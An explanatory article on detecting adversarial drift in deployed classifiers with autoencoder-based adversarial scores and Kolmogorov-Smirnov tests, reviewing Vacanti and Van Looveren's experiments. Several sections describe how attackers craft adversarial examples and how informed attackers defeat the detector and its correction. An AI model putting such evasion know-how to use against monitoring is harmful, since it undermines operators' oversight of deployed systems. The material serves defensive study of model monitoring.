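# Adversarial-score drift detection: finding malicious changes in a deployed model's input data

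## What is a malicious change in input data?

Adversarial-score drift detection is a way to monitor a machine-learning model after its release. It applies mainly to classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. For each input, the monitoring software computes an adversarial score, which tends to be high when someone has altered the input to fool the model. It then compares the scores of recent inputs with those of trusted ones and raises an alarm if the recent scores are higher. The method draws on research into attacks on machine learning and on the statistics of data that change over time.

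### A failure without an error message

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, trained a classifier that named the right digit for 99.28% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They then altered those images with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch its answer. The changes were nearly invisible to a person, but they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.58%.

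Suppose a bank used this classifier to read cheques. The software would not break, because the classifier would still return a digit for every altered image, in the right format and at the usual speed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", whereas a well-designed conventional program would give a warning. The operator of a live system could detect the failure directly by comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers, called true labels, but often does not have them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that report this problem. It says that labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". For example, a hospital that treats a patient because a model predicted a crisis may never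 learn whether the prediction was right.

Labels are scarce partly because they are expensive, since in many fields a person has to supply each one. Many models also predict future events, so their labels aren't available until later. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, so any day's predictions can't be fully checked until two weeks later.

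Delays in getting labels can be enough to stop an alarm that depends on them from going off. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a test of such an alarm on a simulated mental-health classifier. The alarm was meant to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. It went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never went off before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. This is why there is interest in methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

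### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

A classifier usually returns a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. For a clearly written 4, the probabilities might be 0.97 for "4", 0.02 for "9" and almost 0 for each of the other digits. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. If x is the original image, δ the change and C(x) the predicted class, the attacker looks for the smallest δ for which C(x + δ) differs from C(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

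An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, and then move each pixel in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, changing every pixel by the same small amount ε. Vacanti and Van Looveren's MNIST classifier still had 91% accuracy with ε at 0.1, but only 17% with ε at 0.3, where the tampering is fairly easy to see. Slower attacks such as Carlini-Wagner refine the changes over many steps and do more damage with less visible changes.

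The idea predates modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and dates the first effective gradient-based attacks to 2013. It also describes cases outside the laboratory. In one, researchers examined 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimisation. In another, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. A detector that does well against Carlini-Wagner may or may not detect simpler changes such as a cropped logo.

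All of these are evasion attacks, the main subject here, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model at prediction time. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself before release. Backdoor attacks combine both, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to live inputs to trigger the wrong answer. Monitoring live inputs has a chance of catching a backdoor only when the pattern appears in them.

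How hard an attack is to detect depends on what the attacker knows, and Vacanti and Van Looveren distinguish three levels:

- A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the model's answers, which may be bare class names or full probabilities.
- A grey-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal weights, but nothing about the detector that guards it.
- A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the detector, and can search for a change that fools both at once. The plainer name "informed attacker" will do for this case.

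Papers use the labels differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's design but not its weights. They define white-box evasion as requiring full knowledge of the model, which includes a detector in some cases but not others. A published result against "white-box" attacks may therefore not apply to an informed attacker, so the reader has to check.

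An attacker can succeed without knowing how the model works. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it and send them to the real target. Vassilev and colleagues also note that researchers have often published defences tested on weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker it was measured against.

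### Kinds of drift

A single altered image barely changes the overall pattern of traffic, but a steady stream of them causes drift. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide from the company that makes the monitoring library Alibi Detect, sorts drift into three kinds. In the definitions that follow, X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels and P for a probability distribution.

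Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. Seldon gives the example of a classifier that predicts which of two parties a person will vote for from their economic and social views. If the two groups of voters move closer together in their views, more of them fall near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure, and accuracy drops. Accuracy may even improve if the groups move apart.

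Prior drift is a change in the class proportions, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the input. In the voting example, a new policy might lead people to vote only on social questions, so that someone whose views haven't changed since last year now votes for the other party.

These kinds of drift overlap. During a pneumonia outbreak, more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same, which is prior drift. P(Y|X) also changes, because a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that real changes often fit these categories, because an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change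 its symptoms.

Adversarial examples mostly fall under covariate drift. A person still reads the altered 4 as a 4, so the change is in the kind of image the model receives, not in the correct answer. This helps when labels are unavailable, because prior drift and concept drift are especially hard to detect without them.

### Two meanings of "malicious"

Seldon calls any drift that degrades a model's performance "malicious". Seldon's *Alibi Detect v0.8.0*, a release announcement, adds that any of the three kinds of drift can do this. Malicious drift doesn't have to be intentional; a new hospital scanner could cause it, for example. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between "malignant" and "benign" shifts, as do Podkopaev and Ramdas between "harmful" and "benign" ones.

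There is no agreed size at which a drop in performance becomes harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the operator fix a tolerance in advance, for instance a 10% fall in accuracy, and treat anything smaller as benign. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, bases the cut-off on the size of the test sample. With 1,280 cases, a shift counts as harmful if the drop exceeds about 4.8 percentage points, which is too large to attribute to sampling noise. This rule is convenient for research, but a larger sample would lower the cut-off and turn some benign shifts into harmful ones with no change in the model's accuracy. For a live system's operator, a tolerance based on the consequences of errors makes more sense.

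Other authors have an attacker in mind. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, write of "adversarial drift" and give it three marks. Only the inputs of one class change, namely the attackers' own. The change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers probe it before they try to evade it. And the aim is always to make that classifier fail. The restriction to one class suits a spam filter or an intrusion detector, where the attackers' messages form a class of their own. It fits the digit images badly, since an attacker there could alter any of the ten. (Sethi and Kantardzic also call the attackers' class "Malicious", which gives the word yet another use.)

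From here on, harmful drift means drift that lowers the model's accuracy, whatever its cause, and deliberate drift means drift that someone causes in order to make the model fail. Either can occur without the other. Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, so a classifier trained on slides from some hospitals can lose accuracy on slides from another without anyone intending it. An attack may also fail, or affect too few inputs to change accuracy noticeably. Ten successful adversarial examples among 10,000 inputs lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if each one is an expensive fraud. An adversarial score depends on the input and not on the sender's motives, so whether a statistical test can establish intent is a separate question.

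### Deciding whether the data have changed

Two samples of data almost always differ, so an alarm needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. One such rule is a two-sample test. The operator compares a reference set of trusted, normal inputs with a batch of recent inputs, and the test measures the gap between them. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.

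In an invented example, five reference images have adversarial scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and a batch of three recent images has scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The batch average is 0.73, against 0.32 for the reference set. If nothing had changed, any three of these eight scores would have been equally likely to end up in the batch. There are 56 ways to choose three scores from eight, and only two give an average at least as high as the batch's, so the p-value is 2/56, or about 0.036. At the common threshold of 0.05, the batch triggers an alarm.

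The choice of test can change the result. Applied to the same scores, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, which give the share of each sample at or below a given value. Four of the five reference scores are at or below 0.4 and none of the batch scores are, so the gap is 0.8. Eight of the 56 arrangements produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.14 and there is no alarm. The KS test is less sensitive here partly because it counts a fall in the scores as well as a rise. Both tests work on single numbers. For high-dimensional data, such as whole images, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from pairwise similarities. It is large when the members of each sample resemble one another more than they resemble members of the other sample.

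The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, which is how often a test raises an alarm when there is nothing to detect. At a threshold of 0.05, one normal batch in twenty will trigger an alarm, so an operator who tests a batch every hour can expect a false alarm roughly once a day. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers test power, which is how often the test raises an alarm when there is an attack.

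Power also depends heavily on batch size. Rabanser and colleagues made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method and ran KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities, at a threshold of 0.05. The tests detected the change in 13% of trials with 10 images, 43% with 100 and 90% with 10,000. Those figures pool trials in which a tenth, half or all of the images were adversarial. Across the changes they tried, detection was hardest when only a tenth of the data was affected. An attacker who mixes a few altered inputs into normal traffic would presumably be even harder to catch.

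AUC ("area under the curve") measures the quality of the score. It is the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If all three batch images in the example were adversarial, they would form 15 pairs with the reference images. The adversarial image scores higher in 14 of those pairs, so the AUC would be 0.93. Power describes whole batches, so a score with a mediocre AUC can still support a powerful test if the batch is large and enough of it has been altered for the small differences to add up.

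## How does an adversarial score become a drift test?

The sensitivity of a batch test is limited by the scores it compares. Vacanti and Van Looveren, who worked at Seldon, published a method for computing such a score in February 2020, and Seldon's Alibi Detect library later offered it as a drift detector. A second neural network produces a substitute for each input, and the classifier makes a prediction for both the input and its substitute. The score is the difference between the two predictions, which is small for normal inputs and usually larger for adversarial examples.

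### Why a faithful copy keeps the attack

The second network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the input x into a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list into a reconstruction, x′ = AE(x), the same size as x. For the MNIST digits, Vacanti and Van Looveren's encoder reduced 784 pixel values to 10 numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reduced 3,072 values to 40.

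Developers usually train an autoencoder to copy its input. The training software feeds it normal images, measures the squared difference between each pixel and its copy, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. The network has to compress each image into a short list of numbers that can't hold every detail, so it has to use what normal images have in common.

Meng and Chen (2017) built a defence called *MagNet* on this property. They assumed that normal images fill only a small region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples mostly lie outside it. An autoencoder trained on normal images should then either copy an adversarial example badly or pull it back towards the normal region. MagNet therefore treats a large copying error as a sign of attack. It can also compare the classifier's predictions before and after copying, which Meng and Chen found more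 sensitive to powerful attacks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) got its main positive result from the same kind of comparison, using the change in a deepfake detector's output when software cleans the image first.

Vacanti and Van Looveren kept the comparison of predictions but objected to training the autoencoder on pixel error. Because the attacker's change δ is tiny in the pixels, this training does little to make the autoencoder remove it. If the autoencoder copies its input well, x′ is very close to x + δ, and a classifier that misclassifies x + δ will probably misclassify x′ too. With a perfect copy, the two predictions would be identical and every attack would score zero.

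*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) had already described a related problem. A network that removes adversarial noise from the pixels may leave a little behind, which the classifier's layers amplify until the prediction is wrong again. The paper's solution was to train the noise remover on pairs of clean and attacked images to restore the classifier's internal or final outputs.

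The argument about faithful copies has a limit, because an autoencoder that reduces a photograph to 40 numbers can't copy it faithfully. When Vacanti and Van Looveren passed attacked CIFAR-10 photographs through a copying autoencoder, their stronger classifier got between 16% and 17% of them right, whichever attack they had used. If the attacks had survived copying and caused the errors, accuracy should have varied with the attack, so it is more likely that the copies were too blurred for the classifier. Whether a copy keeps the attack or is too blurred, the pixels are a poor training target because they don't capture how the classifier responds.

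### Training on the classifier's prediction

Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder may turn x into any image at all, as long as the classifier's prediction stays the same. If M(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for x, training minimises

KL(M(x) || M(AE(x))),

averaged over normal training images. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same classes,

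KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where the sum runs over the classes i. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, and becomes very large when Q gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under P.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The classifier computes M(x) for each image in a group of 128 normal images.
2. The autoencoder turns each x into x′, and the classifier computes M(x′).
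3. The software averages the divergences between M(x) and M(x′) and calculates how each weight in the autoencoder affects that average.
4. It adjusts the autoencoder's weights slightly to reduce the average, then takes the next group.

Vacanti and Van Looveren trained for 50 passes over the whole training set. The classifier's weights stay frozen throughout, so the deployed model is exactly the one its owner tested. Freezing also rules out a useless solution in which the classifier learns to give every image the same prediction, which would bring the divergence to zero.

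The procedure needs no true labels or adversarial examples, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attack will come. However, it needs access to the classifier's internals, because step 3 traces the effect of each weight through the classifier. An operator who only rents a model through a web service could not train the autoencoder this way.

Nothing requires x′ to match the pixels of x, so the reconstructions can look strange. Vacanti and Van Looveren say that reconstructions of attacked photographs look like noise at first glance, although the classifier assigns them to the right class. Developers who want more recognisable reconstructions can add a pixel penalty in Seldon's training code, but its default weight is zero.

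Because of this training, an attacked image and its reconstruction get different predictions. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, so the autoencoder should turn both into nearly the same x′. The attacker has fitted δ to the classifier's decision boundaries around x, but x′ lies in another part of the space of images, where the boundaries have different shapes and δ has no special effect. M(x′) therefore stays close to the prediction for the clean image, while the prediction for the attacked image switches to another class.

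There is no proof that this must happen. The autoencoder was trained only on normal images, so its response to altered ones has to be tested by experiment. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can also look for a δ that changes the predictions for both the input and its reconstruction.

### Calculating the score

The adversarial score is the same divergence, calculated for one input:

S(x) = KL(M(x) || M(x′)).

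The classifier has to compute M(x) anyway, so each score costs one pass through the autoencoder and one extra pass through the classifier.

The table gives four invented inputs to a classifier with two classes, A and B. All four really belong to class A.

| Input | M(x): A, B | M(x′): A, B | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Attacked | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.15 | 1.05 |
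| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Normal, but misclassified | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.18 |

For the normal input in the top row, class A contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.020, and class B contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.12), or about −0.018, for a total of 0.002. For the attacked input below it, class A contributes −0.29 and class B contributes 1.34, for a total of 1.05, which is more than 500 times the normal score.

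The other two rows are harder cases. If an attack moves an image only just past the decision boundary, the classifier is nearly undecided before and after reconstruction, so the score is low. An unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong can score higher. If the classifier puts it in class B but the reconstruction picks up features of class A, the predictions disagree without any attack. Scores of normal and attacked inputs can therefore overlap.

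Attackers have some control over this. Meng and Chen describe a confidence setting in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Raising it makes the attack search for a wrong answer that the model gives more confidently, which often requires a larger change to the image. Lowering it should produce more cases like the third row. These would be harder to detect by their scores, though the model's confidence in the wrong answers would also be visibly low.

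The score depends on the order of the two predictions. With M(x′) first, the attacked input in the second row would score 0.98 instead of 1.05. MagNet avoids this dependence on order by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each prediction with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. With this measure, the same attacked input would score 0.23.

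### Flagging and correcting single inputs

The score can be used to flag individual inputs. The software flags an input x as adversarial if its score S(x) is above a threshold t. Setting t requires only normal data. The operator scores a sample of normal inputs and chooses t so that a small, fixed share of those scores exceed it.

Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for this detector, recommends setting the threshold so that about 95% of the sample scores below it, even when the operator believes that every input is normal. Some of those inputs will be misclassified, like the one in the last row of the table, and others may happen to look adversarial. The default in Seldon's source code is 99%. For a service with 10,000 normal inputs a day, the 95% threshold would raise about 500 false flags and the 99% threshold about 100, but the 99% threshold will miss more attacks.

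The normal sample should contain only inputs that the autoencoder did not train on. Training lowers the scores of the training images, so a threshold based on them may be too low for new images and produce more false flags than intended. The example in Seldon's documentation uses training images, but Seldon's worked demonstration, *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, uses test images, which is safer.

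If an input's score is above t, the system flags it and tries to correct the classification by returning the most probable class in M(x′). Otherwise, it returns the most probable class in M(x), as it would without the detector. Suppose t is 0.5 in the example. The system flags the attacked input with a score of 1.05 and correctly returns class A, because the classifier gives the reconstruction a probability of 0.85 for A. It doesn't flag the attacked input with a score of 0.05, so it returns the wrong class.

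False flags do less damage here than in a system that rejects every flagged input. The user still gets an answer, usually the same one, because the reconstruction of a normal image tends to keep its class. If the classifier was wrong about a normal image, the correction may fix the error. The software returns the original, reconstructed and corrected predictions separately, so an operator who doesn't trust the correction can keep the original answers and only record the flags.

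### Temperature scaling and hidden layers

Vacanti and Van Looveren also tried two refinements, and each raised accuracy by roughly one to two percentage points on photographs altered by the strongest attacks.

Temperature scaling makes the classifier's predictions more decisive before the autoencoder tries to match them. On CIFAR-10 the classifier often spreads its probability over several classes, which makes it harder for the autoencoder to learn where one class ends and the next begins. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

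M(x)ᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ M(x)ⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature T of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. At T = 0.5, the value that worked best against the strong attacks on CIFAR-10, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a prediction of (0.90, 0.10) becomes about (0.99, 0.01). A lower temperature is not always better, because training uses no true labels, and sharpening a wrong prediction teaches the autoencoder to preserve the mistake with more confidence.

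The code scales only M(x), not M(x′), in both training and scoring. An operator who changes T therefore has to retrain the autoencoder and recompute the threshold and all reference scores. Otherwise, lowering T to 0.5 would raise the score of the normal input in the table's top row from 0.002 to about 0.09, and a later test could falsely indicate an attack because of the new setting.

The other refinement compares the classifier's internal activity as well as its final answer. A neural network processes an image in layers, and two images can receive similar final probabilities after quite different processing on the way. Let F(x) be the output of one hidden layer, written as a long list of numbers. An extra layer with weights W and b reduces it to a shorter list that behaves like a set of probabilities:

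y(x) = softmax(W·F(x) + b).

Softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The training loss then becomes

KL(M(x) || M(x′)) + λ × KL(y(x) || y(x′)),

where λ sets the weight of the hidden layer. For ResNet-56, the stronger of their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, Vacanti and Van Looveren reduced the hidden layer to 20 numbers. The gain depended on which layer they used. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it ranged from almost nothing for the earliest of the four layers they tried to about one percentage point for the latest. In Alibi Detect, the hidden-layer divergence also counts towards the adversarial score.

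Vacanti and Van Looveren train W together with the autoencoder, so W could in principle shrink to zero. Then y(x) would be the same for every image, and the added term would vanish without the autoencoder having learned anything from it. The gain in accuracy suggests that this did not happen in their experiments.

### Testing a batch of scores

The score can also be used to detect drift, but the original paper did not run the drift test that an operator would need. Vacanti and Van Looveren took CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. They compared images where the corruption had turned a right prediction into a wrong one against images whose prediction had not changed. A KS test found that the two groups' scores differed, which is evidence that the score reflects harm to the classifier. An operator could not repeat this test on live traffic, because sorting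 the images requires the true labels and a clean version of every image.

In *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (July 2020), Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues presented drift detection on adversarial scores as a way to find "malicious data drift", by which Seldon means harmful drift. They added that Alibi Detect already supported it. Alibi Detect's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10* has code for the procedure, which compares the scores of new images with those of trusted ones and so needs no labels.

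The operator first chooses a reference set, again from normal inputs that the autoencoder did not train on. The CIFAR-10 demonstration uses 5,000 test images. The software computes the reference set's adversarial scores once and stores them. When a new batch arrives, the software scores it with the same autoencoder and classifier, runs a KS test on the two sets of scores, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen level, normally 0.05. The drift test does not use the single-input threshold t or the correction step.

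Reducing each image to one score also simplifies the statistics, because a single test needs no correction for multiple testing. Running KS tests on the classifier's ten class probabilities would instead produce ten p-values and ten chances of a false alarm. Alibi Detect compensates by dividing the significance level by ten (the Bonferroni correction), so each probability has to show a stronger change.

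If F_ref(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of reference scores and new scores at or below s, the KS statistic is

D = max |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|.

For samples of n and m scores that are not too small, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

D depends only on the order of the scores. If an attacked input already scores higher than every normal one, raising its score from 1 to 50 doesn't change D. A few extreme values therefore can't set off the alarm by themselves, which is useful because the KL divergence has no upper limit.

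Suppose the reference set and the new batch each contain 200 inputs, so the critical value is 1.358 × √(400/40,000), or about 0.136. Take a score that 5% of normal inputs exceed. In the reference set, 190 of the 200 inputs score at or below it, so F_ref is 0.95. In the new batch, the attacker has altered 40 inputs (20%), all of which score above it. Of the 160 normal inputs, 8 (5%) also score above it. That leaves 152 of the 200 at or below it, so F_new is 0.76.

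The gap at this point is 0.95 − 0.76 = 0.19. D is the largest gap at any point, so it is at least 0.19. This is above 0.136, so the test raises an alarm. The p-value is at most about 0.0015.

The alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify the attacked inputs. To find them, the operator can go back to flagging single inputs. With t set at the same score, this would flag 48 inputs in the new batch, 40 of them attacked. In a batch without an attack, it would flag about 10 inputs, all of them false alarms. Flagging alone therefore produces false alarms every day, and the batch test helps show when there are more flags than chance would explain.

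The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let f be the attacked share of the batch, d the share of attacked inputs that score above some value, and a the share of normal inputs that do. Apart from random variation, the gap at that value is

f × (d − a).

In the example, the gap is 0.20 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.19. The KS test effectively uses the score value at which d − a is largest, so the operator doesn't have to choose one in advance. If d and a stay the same, the gap passes 0.136 once about 14.3% of the batch is under attack, or 29 inputs out of 200. With a weaker score, a larger share of the batch must be under attack to raise an alarm. If only half of the attacked inputs exceed the chosen value, the gap for a 20% attack falls to 0.20 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.09, which is too small for an alarm unless another value separates the two groups better. When attacks are rare, f is small, so the operator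 needs larger samples to lower the critical value.

The operator also chooses the direction of the test. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the guide to this detector, gives a two-sided test as the default, so an alarm can mean that scores have risen or fallen. To test only for a rise, the operator would choose the one-sided option "greater". This is easy to get wrong because "greater" means that F_ref is greater than F_new, and F_new falls when the new scores rise. In the example, this test would lower the critical value from 0.136 to about 0.122, and 26 attacked inputs would be enough for an alarm instead of 29.

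A one-sided test suits an operator who expects attackers to know nothing about the detector. An informed attacker, however, may try to keep the score low and could overshoot, producing a batch that scores lower than normal traffic. Only the two-sided test might detect that, but it would also react to a harmless run of unusually easy images.

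## How well did the autoencoder score perform in its first experiments?

Vacanti and Van Looveren tested their score in early 2020 on three collections of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which replaces MNIST's digits with grey pictures of clothing. They trained one classifier each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, a simple network with 80.24% accuracy and the stronger ResNet-56 with 93.15%. They attacked the classifiers with three methods from 2019 or earlier: the fast gradient sign method at three strengths, and the strong attacks Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE.

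### Attackers who knew only the classifier

The score's AUC against Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE attacks was 0.9992 on MNIST and about 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, it was 0.9301 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.8880 for SLIDE. An AUC of 0.8880 means that a random normal image scores higher than a random attacked one about one time in nine. The CIFAR-10 figures cover only successful attacks, because Seldon's code leaves out attacked images whose predicted class did not change.

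Vacanti and Van Looveren also measured the classifier's accuracy on reconstructions of attacked images. They compared their prediction-matching autoencoder with an ordinary one of the same design, trained to copy pixels. The table gives the accuracies for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary autoencoder | Attack, prediction-matching autoencoder |
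|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.28% | 0.58% | 98.87% | 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.62% | 10.50% | 91.73% | 92.11% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 80.24% | 0.01% | 60.22% | 75.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.15% | 0.00% | 16.50% | 80.48% |

The new training target helped ResNet-56 by far the most, raising accuracy from 16.5% to about 80%. It added about 15 percentage points for the simple CIFAR-10 classifier and only 0.4 for the two grey collections. Much of the ResNet-56 gap probably comes from that classifier's trouble with blurred copies, since the simple classifier still got 60% right with an ordinary autoencoder. The new target also helped a cruder autoencoder with a single hidden layer on each side. With that autoencoder, ResNet-56 reached 52.75% accuracy when the training target was to match predictions, and about 10%, no better than guessing, when it was to copy pixels.

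The ResNet-56 figure of 80.48% comes from sending every attacked photograph through the autoencoder. An operator can't do that, because they don't know which photographs were attacked. Seldon's demonstration is closer to practice because it corrects only photographs that score above 2.67, a threshold that 5% of normal test photographs exceed. On a mixture of 1,600 normal photographs and 400 altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, correction raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.05%, a net gain of 165 correct classifications.

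If the system had flagged all 400 altered photographs, it would have recovered about 322 of them. The roughly 80 expected false flags can't explain the whole shortfall. Even if every one had turned a right answer into a wrong one, about 77 altered photographs that the autoencoder could have corrected must have scored below the threshold. The detector therefore missed nearly a fifth of the attacks, and perhaps more, despite an AUC of 0.93.

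The threshold is high because some normal photographs also get high scores. If an attack leaves the classifier almost certain of a wrong class, the score is about −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gives that class when it sees the reconstruction. The score exceeds the threshold of 2.67 only if q is below about 7%. If the classifier gave the right class 80% and the wrong one 20% on the reconstruction, using that prediction would correct the answer, but the score would be about 1.6, too low to trigger the correction.

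### Informed attackers

The correction failed against attackers who knew both the classifier and the autoencoder. The Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE attacks reduced accuracy on the reconstructions to almost 0% on all three datasets.

The autoencoder score's AUC stayed above 0.97 on MNIST for every attack. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.8544 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.8715 for SLIDE. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.7673 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.7268 for SLIDE, and close to 0.85 for the fast gradient sign method, which was easier to detect. An AUC of 0.7268 means that a normal image scores higher than an attacked one more than a quarter of the time, so a threshold that catches most attacks would also flag a large share of normal traffic.

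Vacanti and Van Looveren reply that these attacks did little harm to the classifier itself. The attacks targeted the prediction for the reconstruction, and the prediction for the input mostly stayed right. ResNet-56's accuracy on the attacked photographs was 90.57% for Carlini-Wagner and 92.26% for SLIDE, compared with 93.15% without an attack. An operator who only recorded the flags and kept the classifier's original answers would have lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. With automatic correction, each flag would have replaced an answer that was usually right with one that was almost always wrong, so a more sensitive detector would have done more damage.

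This reply also shows that we can infer little from the AUCs about a more relevant attack. Someone who wants the bank to misread a cheque needs the classifier to be wrong and the score to stay low, so the classifier has to predict the same wrong class for the input and its reconstruction. The attacks in the experiment pushed the two predictions apart, which tends to raise the score. Vacanti and Van Looveren give no result for an attacker who fools the classifier while keeping the score low. The AUC for that attacker could be well below 0.73.

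They also argue that the attacks transferred poorly. When they replaced the autoencoder with a version saved earlier in its training, accuracy on the same attacked photographs rose from almost 0% to 67.59% for Carlini-Wagner and 73.87% for SLIDE. They therefore suggest keeping several saved versions and letting them vote with the classifier on each flagged input, so that an attacker would have to fool a weighted majority. This would take little extra computation, because one training run produces all the versions.

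The evidence for this idea is thin. The paper gives a formula for the vote but no results. Vacanti and Van Looveren swapped in an earlier stage of the same autoencoder, not one with a different design, and the attackers had not prepared for the swap. An attacker who knows about the vote can search for a change that fools most of its members. The paper also reports the swap's effect only on the corrected answers, not on the AUC.

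### Photographs with natural corruptions

Vacanti and Van Looveren's drift experiment took its corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, noise, fog, frost and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. Seldon's code for the experiment uses 19 kinds of corruption, which makes 190,000 images at each level. ResNet-56's accuracy fell steadily as severity rose.

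The harmed images, whose predictions the corruption had made wrong, had an average score between 2.91 and 5.87 times as high as that of images whose predictions had not changed. At every level, the KS test between the two groups gave a p-value so small that it was printed as 0.0. Vacanti and Van Looveren conclude that the score is a robust measure of how harmful a shift is. Seldon's current documentation still presents the experiment under the heading "Malicious Data Drift".

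The tiny p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, because with groups this large a KS test can detect a gap of about one percentage point between the cumulative distributions. The test also assumes independent observations, but these images are 19 versions of the same 10,000 photographs. The ratio of 2.91 to 5.87 is better evidence because a larger sample wouldn't inflate it.

A bigger problem is the sorting by outcome, which a live monitor can't do without true labels. In an unsorted batch, the unharmed images dilute the harmed ones. Suppose a corruption turns 10% of predictions wrong, and half of those harmed images score above a value that only 5% of other images exceed. With sorted groups, the gap at that value is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, which a KS test can detect with about 20 images in each group. Without sorting, the gap shrinks to 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045. The batch and the reference set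 would then each need about 1,800 images for the expected gap to reach the 5% critical value, because the required sample grows with the square of the dilution.

This calculation assumes that unharmed images score the same as reference images, which may not be true. If fog raises the scores of photographs that the classifier still gets right, the alarm will go off sooner, but it will also go off when the fog does no harm. Vacanti and Van Looveren plot the average score of clean photographs beside the others but don't report a test comparing them. Seldon's code collects the unsorted scores for each severity but never uses them, so adding the test would have taken only a few more lines of code.

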